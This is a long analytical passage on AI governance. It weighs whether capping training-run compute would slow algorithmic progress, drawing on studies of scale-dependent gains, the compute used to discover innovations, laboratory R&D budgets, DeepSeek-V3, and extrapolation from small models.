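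A more worrying possibility is that the LSTMs weren't as good as they could have been. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have published very little on scaling up LSTMs. The standard LSTM recipe includes dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training. Removing dropout lowered the error of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, an improvement that would otherwise take about 8 times as much compute, according to the LSTM's own scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues found this problem, but they accept that they may have missed other settings, perhaps ones that matter more in larger runs. If so, the true gap between the exponents is smaller.

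They checked some obvious alternatives. LSTMs with two layers did worse than LSTMs with one at every size they tried, and their Transformer exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that an earlier careful study found. Previous studies disagree on whether changing the design can alter the exponent. Several found hardly any difference between designs, while a study of speech models found, as they did, that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

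Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test training data, post-training or anything invented after 2023. They estimate that better datasets contributed a factor of 3 or less and better tokenizers, which split text into pieces for the model, about 1.7, but they left both out of the total because they considered them too uncertain. The 88% is therefore a share of the gains they could account for. Those gains exclude much of the data work that other people think was the main source of recent progress.

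The result also depends heavily on one invention, the Transformer. Without it, the remaining gain at 2023 run sizes is about 9.5, of which 3.7 comes from the rebalancing. Two inventions are weak evidence for a general rule about how algorithmic progress works.

### Tests on two sizes of GPT

Sanderson and colleagues class an advance as compute-dependent if its main benefits appear only with a lot of compute, and as compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. The compute-dependent advances include the Transformer (a gain of 20 to 50), mixture-of-experts (7 to 11) and sparse attention (4.8 to 7), in which the model processes each word using only some of the earlier words. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding, each with a gain of about 1.7, are compute-independent. In an essay from the same team, Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of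 the cumulative gain.

This classification is looser than requiring f(C) to rise. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored results within the network, counts as compute-dependent although its estimated training gain is 1, because saving memory matters more when people use large models. Mixture-of-experts is classified as compute-dependent partly because of the hardware it needs. Its highest estimated gain, 11, comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

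Sanderson and colleagues then tested several of the changes in nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2, at two sizes. The table gives the gain over the unmodified model.

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
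| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent changes hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the compute-independent changes also varied with size, falling from about 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, these changes would soon provide no gain, which is hard to reconcile with how widely developers of large models use them.

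The tests are probably too small to support a trend in either direction. They cover only two model sizes, and training stopped after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. One result also looks inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a lower error than the unmodified version (3.418 against 3.542). Under the paper's definition, that should give a gain of at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96.

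The nanoGPT results also differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues. Together, the three compute-independent changes gave nearly the product of their individual gains (3.48 compared with 3.65 in the smaller model). So gains may overlap heavily for some sets of changes and hardly at all for others.

FlashAttention is a special case because it does the same arithmetic, with the same FLOP count, but uses the chip's memory better. It cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Both runs would count equally toward a FLOP cap, but with the faster method a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could run more experiments.

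### Whether mixture-of-experts gains grow

A dense model uses all its parameters on every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without needing much more compute per word. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 or less from this, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought thinks this is too low and that the gain grows with scale. If so, even more of past progress depended on scale.

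The largest estimate comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They trained over 100 models and found that splitting the experts into smaller pieces makes the models more efficient. With the best settings, a mixture-of-experts run of 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense run with 20 times as much compute, and a run beyond 10²⁵ FLOP matches a dense run with more than 40 times as much.

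Two studies from 2022 had instead found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks or even reverses as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the earlier studies' experimental setup. One study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models benefit more from additional data, so a fixed dataset holds them back more as they grow. The earlier work also kept each expert at a standard size, which is almost never the best choice. This explanation seems plausible, and it shows that whether an advantage grows or shrinks with scale can depend on what researchers hold fixed.

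Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They also found that the gain grows with compute, but estimated a smaller one, a little over sevenfold for a run of 10²² FLOP. To check this prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters at a time, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, but the dense model took over 7 times as much compute. This is good evidence that the gain is much larger than twofold, but the comparison covers only one size, so it doesn't test whether the gain grows with compute.

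Other work suggests that the gain is smaller, or that it grows little with size. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) illustrates its results with a saving of 40% at 10²⁰ FLOP, which would be a gain of 1.7, compared with 20 for Krajewski and colleagues. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, derives the same exponents as for dense networks when it counts only the parameters in use. On that view, adding experts would mostly change the constants in the scaling law, and the gain would be roughly the same at every size.

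Even if the gain from mixture-of-experts does grow with scale, it grows slowly. An increase from 20 to 40 between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP is about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, and the coefficients that Tian and colleagues fitted imply roughly 25%. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM more than doubles with each tenfold increase. A cap on training compute would therefore leave most of the benefit of mixture-of-experts in place, and calling both improvements "scale-dependent" hides how much more the Transformer's gain depends on scale.

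### Data filtering may work the other way

Some improvements lose value as training runs grow. The clearest candidate is data filtering, one of the few kinds of data work that researchers have tested at different amounts of compute.

Training only on the highest-rated text works well in a short run, but a long run repeats that text many times, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found this in models that link images to text. With little compute, keeping only the top 10 to 20% of the data gave the best results and keeping the top 40% gave the worst. With 20 times as much compute, the order reversed.

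In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether large language models need data filtering at all. They drew a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the raw sample. These larger models could even learn from documents whose words were in random order, presumably because a text that mentions France and Paris together is still informative when scrambled.

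The more text there is, the more compute it takes before filtering stops helping. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text gave better results than filtered text after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, and estimate that raw text would become better than a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pre-training runs so far.

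This too is a very long extrapolation, and it covers only dense models without synthetic data or post-training. But if it is roughly right, developers capped at today's training-run size would stay well within the range where filtering helps. Better filters would then be a safe thing to work on during a pause, though some of the benefit might disappear if much larger runs resumed.

### What a freeze keeps

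A cap on training runs at today's largest size would leave developers with the full benefit of their methods at that size. It would only prevent the gains from growing further, so it does not follow from the above that a cap would stop 88% of algorithmic progress.

If governments had frozen run sizes at the 2017 level just before the Transformer appeared, developers who adopted it would still have gained a factor of about 77, based on figures from Gundlach and colleagues. They would have missed the increase to 352 that came with larger runs by 2023. On a log scale, about three quarters of the gain was available immediately, even though the Transformer is the most scale-dependent improvement anyone has measured. Its inventors also didn't need runs beyond the sizes of the time to show that it worked, since the original Transformer used less compute than the systems it beat.

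Suppose the freeze had come just after the Transformer. In reality, the gain over the LSTM grew from about 77 to 3,360 in the next six years, a further factor of 44. Using the same Transformer in larger runs contributed a factor of 4.6, and the rebalancing, which was worth almost nothing at 2017 sizes, contributed 3.7. Only the remaining factor of 2.6, which came from smaller changes, would still have been available under the freeze. That is a factor of about 1.17 a year. Adding the paper's rough allowances for data and tokenizers raises the total to at most 13, or a little over 1.5 a year.

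These are rough estimates, and the one for smaller changes would be higher if mixture-of-experts is worth more than a factor of 2. Still, progress would have been very fast during a freeze that happened to include a discovery like the Transformer, and otherwise would have been a slow accumulation of small gains.

Forethought makes a related calculation using numbers from the first version of the paper. With run size held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months along the actual trend. Nearly all of this slower progress also comes from the Transformer.

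Under a cap well below today's largest training run, developers would lose gains they already have. If a method multiplies effective compute by 10 at 10²⁶ FLOP but only by 3 at 10²⁴, reducing the largest run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would remove most of the method's advantage as well as 99% of the compute.

### Whether the next improvements will resemble the past ones

Forethought argues that scale dependence could push estimates of future progress at fixed compute either down or up.

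The argument for lowering forecasts of algorithmic progress during a pause is that growing training runs inflated the historical rate at which methods improved. People who expected that rate to continue should expect slower progress if progress at constant compute was slower than they thought.

Suppose researchers draw improvements from a pool. If improvements are scale-independent, there is a single pool with the same contents however large the runs get, so past rates of discovery are a reasonable guide to future ones. If improvements are scale-dependent, each level of compute has its own pool, which opens up when runs become large enough for its contents to matter. The pool at 10²⁷ FLOP could hold far more than the pool at 10²² did, or far less. Past rates are then a weaker guide, so someone who was confident that progress at fixed compute would be slow should become less confident. Forethought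 leans towards there being more to find at larger scales, partly because human brains are largely scaled-up primate brains, yet people can do many things that no other primate can.

The case for lowering the estimate seems more reliable because it rests on experiments, even though their results have to be extrapolated a long way. The case for raising it is mainly a reason to be more uncertain, since nobody has evidence that the newer pools are richer. An analogy with brains doesn't show how many training methods remain undiscovered or how long finding them would take.

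The level of the cap also matters. Developers have been doing runs of 10²² FLOP for years and have presumably found many of the methods that help at that size. Very few have done runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. If each scale has its own pool of useful methods, a cap at today's largest size would leave developers a pool they have barely begun to explore, although each full-size experiment would be extremely expensive.

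Forethought suspects that the benefit of reinforcement learning also depends strongly on scale, because training can reward a model only when it sometimes succeeds at the task. Forethought has no measurements to support this.

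## How much computing power it takes to discover an improvement

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its experiments, less than a millionth of what today's largest training run uses. If most improvements take so little computing power to find, a cap on the largest runs would hardly slow the search for new ones.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated how much computing power it took to discover 36 improvements to pre-training. All 36 are methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, regardless of how well known the original papers were. Barnett chose these models because they were the best open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail.

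For each method, Barnett added up the operations in every training run reported in the paper that introduced it, including runs that only tested variants. He also estimated how many trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s) the hardware could perform. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight P100 chips, with a combined capacity of 85 TFLOP/s. A single H100 can perform about 1,000. When a paper didn't give enough detail, he asked its authors or left the figure blank.

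| Innovation | Year | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | unknown |
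| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | unknown |

A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Nearly all of these are more efficient ways to do the same arithmetic. ZeRO, for example, divides the data that a training run keeps in memory among many chips, so that each chip stores less. The trained model comes out the same, so researchers can test the method with a few steps of training instead of a full run. But they need a lot of chips. ZeRO took the equivalent of about 50 H100s, and a later method for splitting up a run took nearly 500. A limit on hardware could therefore stop this kind of research, even though a limit on total operations wouldn't affect it.

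### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would fit under various compute caps. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in either case. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His test is stricter than most pause proposals because he compares the cap with the total compute for a whole paper rather than its largest run. Even so, a cap at today's largest run would have blocked nothing on his list. The entry that used the most compute is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text ahead instead of one. It took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, and a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 260 times that.

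For much lower caps, the finding that half of the innovations survive depends mostly on older methods, so it is limited evidence about recent research. On Barnett's figures, a cap of 10²² FLOP would have allowed 24 of the 36 innovations, but only one of the eight from 2024. The hardware result is even weaker evidence about recent research, since he has no hardware figures for any of those eight.

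Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the operations used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.1. Performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips can't explain all of this growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow progress. Those levels are 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

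If the computing power needed to discover the median innovation grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP about five years after 2028.

Barnett's data can't establish whether the growth reflects a real need. Researchers with more hardware used more operations, but they may have run bigger experiments simply because they could. In that case, a cap might stop experiments from growing without stopping the discoveries. Alternatively, the easy ideas may be gone and the remaining ones may only show up in larger models, in which case the cap would matter more each year.

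### Reasons the true cost could be higher or lower

Published papers mostly report experiments that worked, so Barnett's figures leave out failed ideas and early exploration. They also leave out post-training, the earlier research that each method built on, and much of the later work that showed the method still helped in bigger models. That later work could take far more computing power than the original experiments. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic often train at the largest scales and don't publish everything they use, so the figures may also miss the discoveries that took the most.

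For a cap at the current frontier, a large undercount of the compute used might not matter much. If every innovation took 100 times the published amount, the most compute-intensive one would have taken just under 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, so no single run could have exceeded that. The undercount matters more for low caps, and for any method that somebody had to prove in one very large run before others would trust it.

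Researchers under a cap would also use compute differently. The leading laboratories had plenty of it in these years and little reason to save it. With less, they could test ideas in smaller models, stop unpromising runs early, or leave the same chips running for longer. Eight H100s working for a year at 40% of their top speed would perform about 10²³ FLOP, enough for 29 of the 36 innovations if total operations were the only obstacle. Barnett adds that researchers short of compute might turn to methods that take less of it to develop and that suit smaller systems. So although his estimates are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, the same innovations might have been possible with less than he estimates.

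### Counting innovations says little about their value

The catalogue gives every innovation the same weight, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain to two of them, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. A cap that blocked 34 innovations but neither of those two might slow progress less than a cap that blocked only the Transformer.

Those two innovations also show that the compute needed to discover an improvement is only loosely related to its value. The Chinchilla study took about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer paper, yet the Transformer brought a far larger gain. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the Transformer and prohibited the Chinchilla study, at least as DeepMind ran it. But developers held to that level would have lost little, because rebalancing model size and training data brings only a small gain in runs as small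 as GPT-2.

Many of the innovations that took little compute to discover don't count as algorithmic progress if progress means needing fewer operations to reach a given capability. Thirteen of the 36 innovations perform the same calculation with less time or memory. Taking GPT-2's training compute as roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 12 of those 13 fit under the cap, but only 9 of the other 23 do. Barnett's "about half" would therefore be closer to 40% for methods that change what the model computes or learns from. The methods that save time or memory would still be useful in a pause, as FlashAttention shows.

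Barnett suggests that future work should compare the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain. That would show whether the most valuable discoveries are starting to require more compute, which is what matters for a compute cap and can't be learned by counting innovations.

### How laboratories divide their compute

According to Barnett's figures, discovering all 36 innovations took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. This is a tiny fraction of the computing power a leading laboratory uses for research.

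Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released or announced around that time. The total is based on press reports of documents shown to investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. The largest final run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

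Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released. They estimated the cost by converting the operations in each run into chip-hours, under a range of assumptions about how busy the chips were, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

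| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them.

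The other 77 to 90% of the spending includes not just small experiments but also generating synthetic data, training models that the company never releases, and the large test runs (often called derisking runs) that prepare for a final run. Experiments account for a smaller share of the computing operations than of the spending, because chips tend to sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or researchers stop to fix problems.

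Still, these budgets far exceed the catalogue's total. The $4.5 billion OpenAI spent outside the final runs would buy about 2.25 billion H100-hours at $2 each. If the chips averaged 20% of their top speed, that is about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly a thousand times the compute reported for all 36 innovations combined. OpenAI presumably wouldn't spend so much if finding and combining good methods took as little compute as the figures in the original papers imply. Those papers are therefore a poor guide to the total compute research requires, though they remain a fair guide to how large a first successful experiment has to be.

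### How much compute a pause would free

Based on the shares above, if a pause stopped every final run and a laboratory gave all the chips this freed to its researchers, compute for other R&D would rise by about 11% at OpenAI, 14% at Z.ai and 29% at MiniMax. These are fairly small increases. A cap at the size of today's largest run would free even less compute, because final runs up to that size could go ahead.

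The boost could be larger if the laboratory also gave up its preparations for bigger models. OpenAI's accounts listed $3 billion for training in 2024, of which the final runs cost $500 million. If the remaining $2.5 billion all went to preparing for larger models, which is surely an exaggeration, a ban on those models would allow OpenAI to move the full $3 billion to research. Its research spending would then rise from $2 billion to $5 billion, a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so this is at best a rough upper limit.

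Growth in the number of chips could easily matter more than either effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. About half of its compute in 2025 went to R&D and the rest to running models for customers. With a million H100s, a laboratory could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

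OpenAI's recent budgets also show that research spending can grow without larger final training runs. Its spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). R&D probably took around $8 billion of the 2025 total. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

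But OpenAI was buying those chips partly because it expected to train larger models later. If a pause looked likely to last, investors might pay for fewer new chips, or they might keep paying because half of the existing capacity already serves customers and better small models would attract more customers. So compute for experiments during a pause depends more on chip purchases than on the share of compute that final training runs use today.

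### DeepSeek-V3 and what it shows about limited compute

People who doubt that progress needs enormous compute often point to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained it under US export controls on 2,048 H800s, which have the same top speed as H100s but worse memory and slower connections between chips. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours. As Josephson points out, Meta used about 11 times as many for Llama 3.1 405B, at 30.84 million H100-hours.

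The well-known $5.576 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on network design, algorithms and data. The five methods in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that DeepSeek developed or tested itself took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, nearly a fifth of the compute used for the final run. This total is a rough minimum for part of the excluded work.

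*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for an open model with 32 billion parameters, illustrates what else a single cost figure omits. The developers tried four learning rates for the first stage of post-training, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing this one setting took about 37,000 chip-hours, while DeepSeek reports that all of V3's final post-training used 5,000.

DeepSeek's methods probably explain a good part of the elevenfold difference with Llama. The most important for reducing the computing power used in training is its mixture-of-experts design, which Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, lacks. Ant Group's researchers found that such a design can cut the computing power needed for a smaller run by a factor of about seven. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which makes training faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations. It trained the model with multi-token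 prediction, which it found to improve benchmark scores, and compressed the information the attention mechanism stores, mainly to make the finished model cheaper to run. Nobody can divide the saving precisely among these methods, because the two models differ in all of them and in their training data.

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a developer with a few thousand chips can find and combine valuable methods. It is much weaker evidence that progress would continue without large runs, because it was a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts it at about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and finds that standard scaling formulas predict its chip-hours quite well. DeepSeek had fewer and worse chips than its American competitors, but no rule capped the size of its training runs. Josephson also classes DeepSeek's most important innovations as compute-dependent.

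DeepSeek could learn from other people's large runs as well. Twelve of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for V3 came from outside DeepSeek. Even when a leading laboratory publishes little, others can benefit because they know where to look once they know that something is possible. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. In a worldwide pause, nobody would be doing larger runs for others to learn from.

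How much this weakens the case depends on the cap. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, so the model's success is little evidence about what is possible under that cap. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed a run 34 times larger and would not have restricted any of DeepSeek's known work on V3.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai provide more recent evidence from companies with little compute. Each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on R&D compute and still released a series of models. If they were getting most of their ideas from the frontier, they would probably need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is larger, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's.

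Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train its own model by distillation. If so, part of MiniMax's progress depended directly on another company's stronger model. The evidence that Z.ai did the same is very weak. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies with such uncertain figures. How a company divides its budget also doesn't show how many of its methods it could have found alone.

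## How well results from small models carry over to large ones

A developer can use a small experiment to choose a method for a large training run only if the result holds at the larger size. Normally the developer finds out by doing the large run. Under a cap, it could still do this for any run the cap allows. If a method worked at a thousandth of the cap but failed at the cap itself, the developer would lose some time and compute and go back to the old method. Until the pause ended, it could only predict whether a method would work above the cap.

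### Building a ladder of models

Suppose a developer is considering a new method for a model with 100 billion parameters. It trains models with perhaps 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters using the old method, and models of the same sizes using the new one. It then fits a scaling law to each set and compares the two curves at 100 billion parameters.

The most widely used scaling law, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is the one that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from:

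L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the error that no model could remove. Researchers choose the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) so that L matches the errors of the small models, then put in the large model's number of parameters N and amount of data D to predict its error.

A developer can also use the formula to divide a compute budget C between a larger model and more data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a bigger N means a smaller D. The lowest error comes from

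N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

At that balance, the removable error L − E falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much data.

The developer also needs hyperparameters for the large model. The best learning rate for a small network is often wrong for a big one, and a search at full size would take too much compute. One solution is to scale each layer's starting values and step sizes with its width, so that the best learning rate stays roughly the same at every size. Another is to find the best settings at several small sizes, fit a trend line to them and extend it to the large model. Lourie and colleagues report that many such methods work reasonably well.

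### The mistake of 2020

The first influential scaling laws for language models, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2020, led developers to train GPT-3, Google's PaLM and other models on too little data for their size. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later corrected the laws.

Lourie and colleagues credit Porian and colleagues (2024) with tracing the disagreement to details of the small experiments. One was whether to count the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. With 50,000 pieces and 256 numbers for each, the table has 12.8 million entries, which is more than the rest of a very small network but a tiny share of a model with 100 billion parameters. Counting the table therefore increases the measured size of small models by a much larger proportion than that of large ones, which changes the slope of the curve.

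Another detail was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. If every run has the same number of warm-up steps, the warm-up takes up much more of a short run than a long one, which makes small models look worse than they should. Porian and colleagues also found that hyperparameters needed separate tuning at each model size. Pearce and Song (2024) also attributed the discrepancy to the use of small models.

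In each of these cases, the small experiments had flaws that researchers could have found and fixed without a larger run. None is a case of a method that works differently at large scale. Researchers didn't discover the mistake from the large runs of those years either. A developer who trains one huge model learns how good its recipe is, but somebody must also train a smaller model on more data with the same compute to find out how good that would have been.

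### Picking the better dataset

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well small models predict which training data will be best for a larger one. They prepared 25 datasets from public collections of text, using different sources and filters. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts per size, for a total of 1,050 models. They then compared the datasets a developer would have picked using the small models with those that produced the best 1-billion-parameter models.

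For every pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the same one produced the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests in both small and large models. Results from models with 150 million parameters matched those from the large models for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each of these small runs used roughly 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run.

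That still leaves about 60 mistakes among the 300 possible pairs. Many probably involved datasets of nearly equal quality, where picking the wrong one makes little difference.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight scaling-law methods, which fit curves to results from several model sizes. None picked the better dataset more often than ranking the datasets at one small size with the same compute. A curve can in theory show that one dataset is improving faster and will overtake another, but with this much random variation, the fitted curves didn't help.

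Forecast accuracy depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the researchers could predict the winner from small models using 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, their predictions were barely better than guessing until they used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves.

Results from small models can fail to carry over partly because a very small model can't answer some questions at all, so it scores near chance whatever its training data. Magnusson and colleagues partly solved this by recording how much probability a small model gave to the right answer, even when it chose a wrong one. They could then predict which training data would do better in a larger model more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the larger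 model's compute.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the same models to explain the differences between tests. They defined a test's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over the last few saved versions from its training run, with both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation between tests in how often small models' results predicted the right winner. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the score of one billion-parameter model varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 saved versions, enough to reverse a close ranking.

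When an improvement found in a small model seems to disappear in a larger one, the cause may be a noisy test. Developers could build better tests during a pause. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging over several saved versions of a model already helps.

They also used models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were within about 2 to 3% on four tests, including MMLU. The target model was larger than DataDecide's, which made prediction harder, but the question was easier because it involved one recipe rather than a choice between two.

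### Rankings that reverse

Some reversals are much too large to be noise. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how many times to repeat a small, valuable collection of text. They mixed 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of specialised text with general web text at a ratio of four to one, and varied the number of passes through the specialised text.

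On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8, but a model with 80 million did better with 8. To check that this wasn't due to chance, Wang and Kanamori trained models with 520 million parameters twelve times at each setting. The error was lower with 8 passes in all twelve comparisons, by about 0.5, even though 16 passes meant twice as much training.

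More training lowers the error, but too many passes over the same data make the model worse on new text of the same kind. As models grow, this harm increases faster than the benefit, so the best number of passes falls. The change is large, but its direction is predictable, so researchers can adjust for it.

Wang and Kanamori shortlisted several options for the number of passes rather than predicting a single winner. They measured how far each option fell behind the best one at three small model sizes, extended that trend to the target size, and kept the three most promising. On collections of medical papers and court decisions, the shortlist contained the best of the seven options they had originally planned to test, at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Using the 80-million-parameter winner at 520 million would have raised the error by 0.85 on the medical papers and 2.49 on the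 court decisions. Keeping the top three from the 80-million-parameter models also missed the best option.

This suggests that developers could prepare for larger runs during a pause by narrowing seven options down to three. Only the final choice would have to wait until they were allowed to test those three at the larger size.

Microsoft already takes account of repetition when it tests new methods. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) explains that the ladder for Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 model keeps the amount of data per active parameter and the number of repetitions of each data source the same at every size. If repetition varied with size, the small models might train on little repeated text while the final model trained on a lot, and the small experiments would favour settings that suit fresh data.

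### Hundreds of settings for each small model

Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning, rather than small size, led other researchers to conclude that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on a model with 268 million.

Four randomly chosen combinations of hyperparameters at each model size were too few to reveal any scaling law, and 16 were too few to estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but its forecasts were weak. With 256, the forecasts were accurate. The method of counting parameters made little difference by comparison. Lowering the learning rate over the course of each run cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

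Small models need a lot of tuning because few hyperparameter settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If this trend continues, good hyperparameters will be easiest to find at the last step up to a large model, contrary to the common view that everything becomes more delicate with size.

A thorough search is practical only because tiny models take so little compute to train. If data grows in step with model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Almost any proposed cap would leave a laboratory enough compute for such searches, and many universities have enough too.

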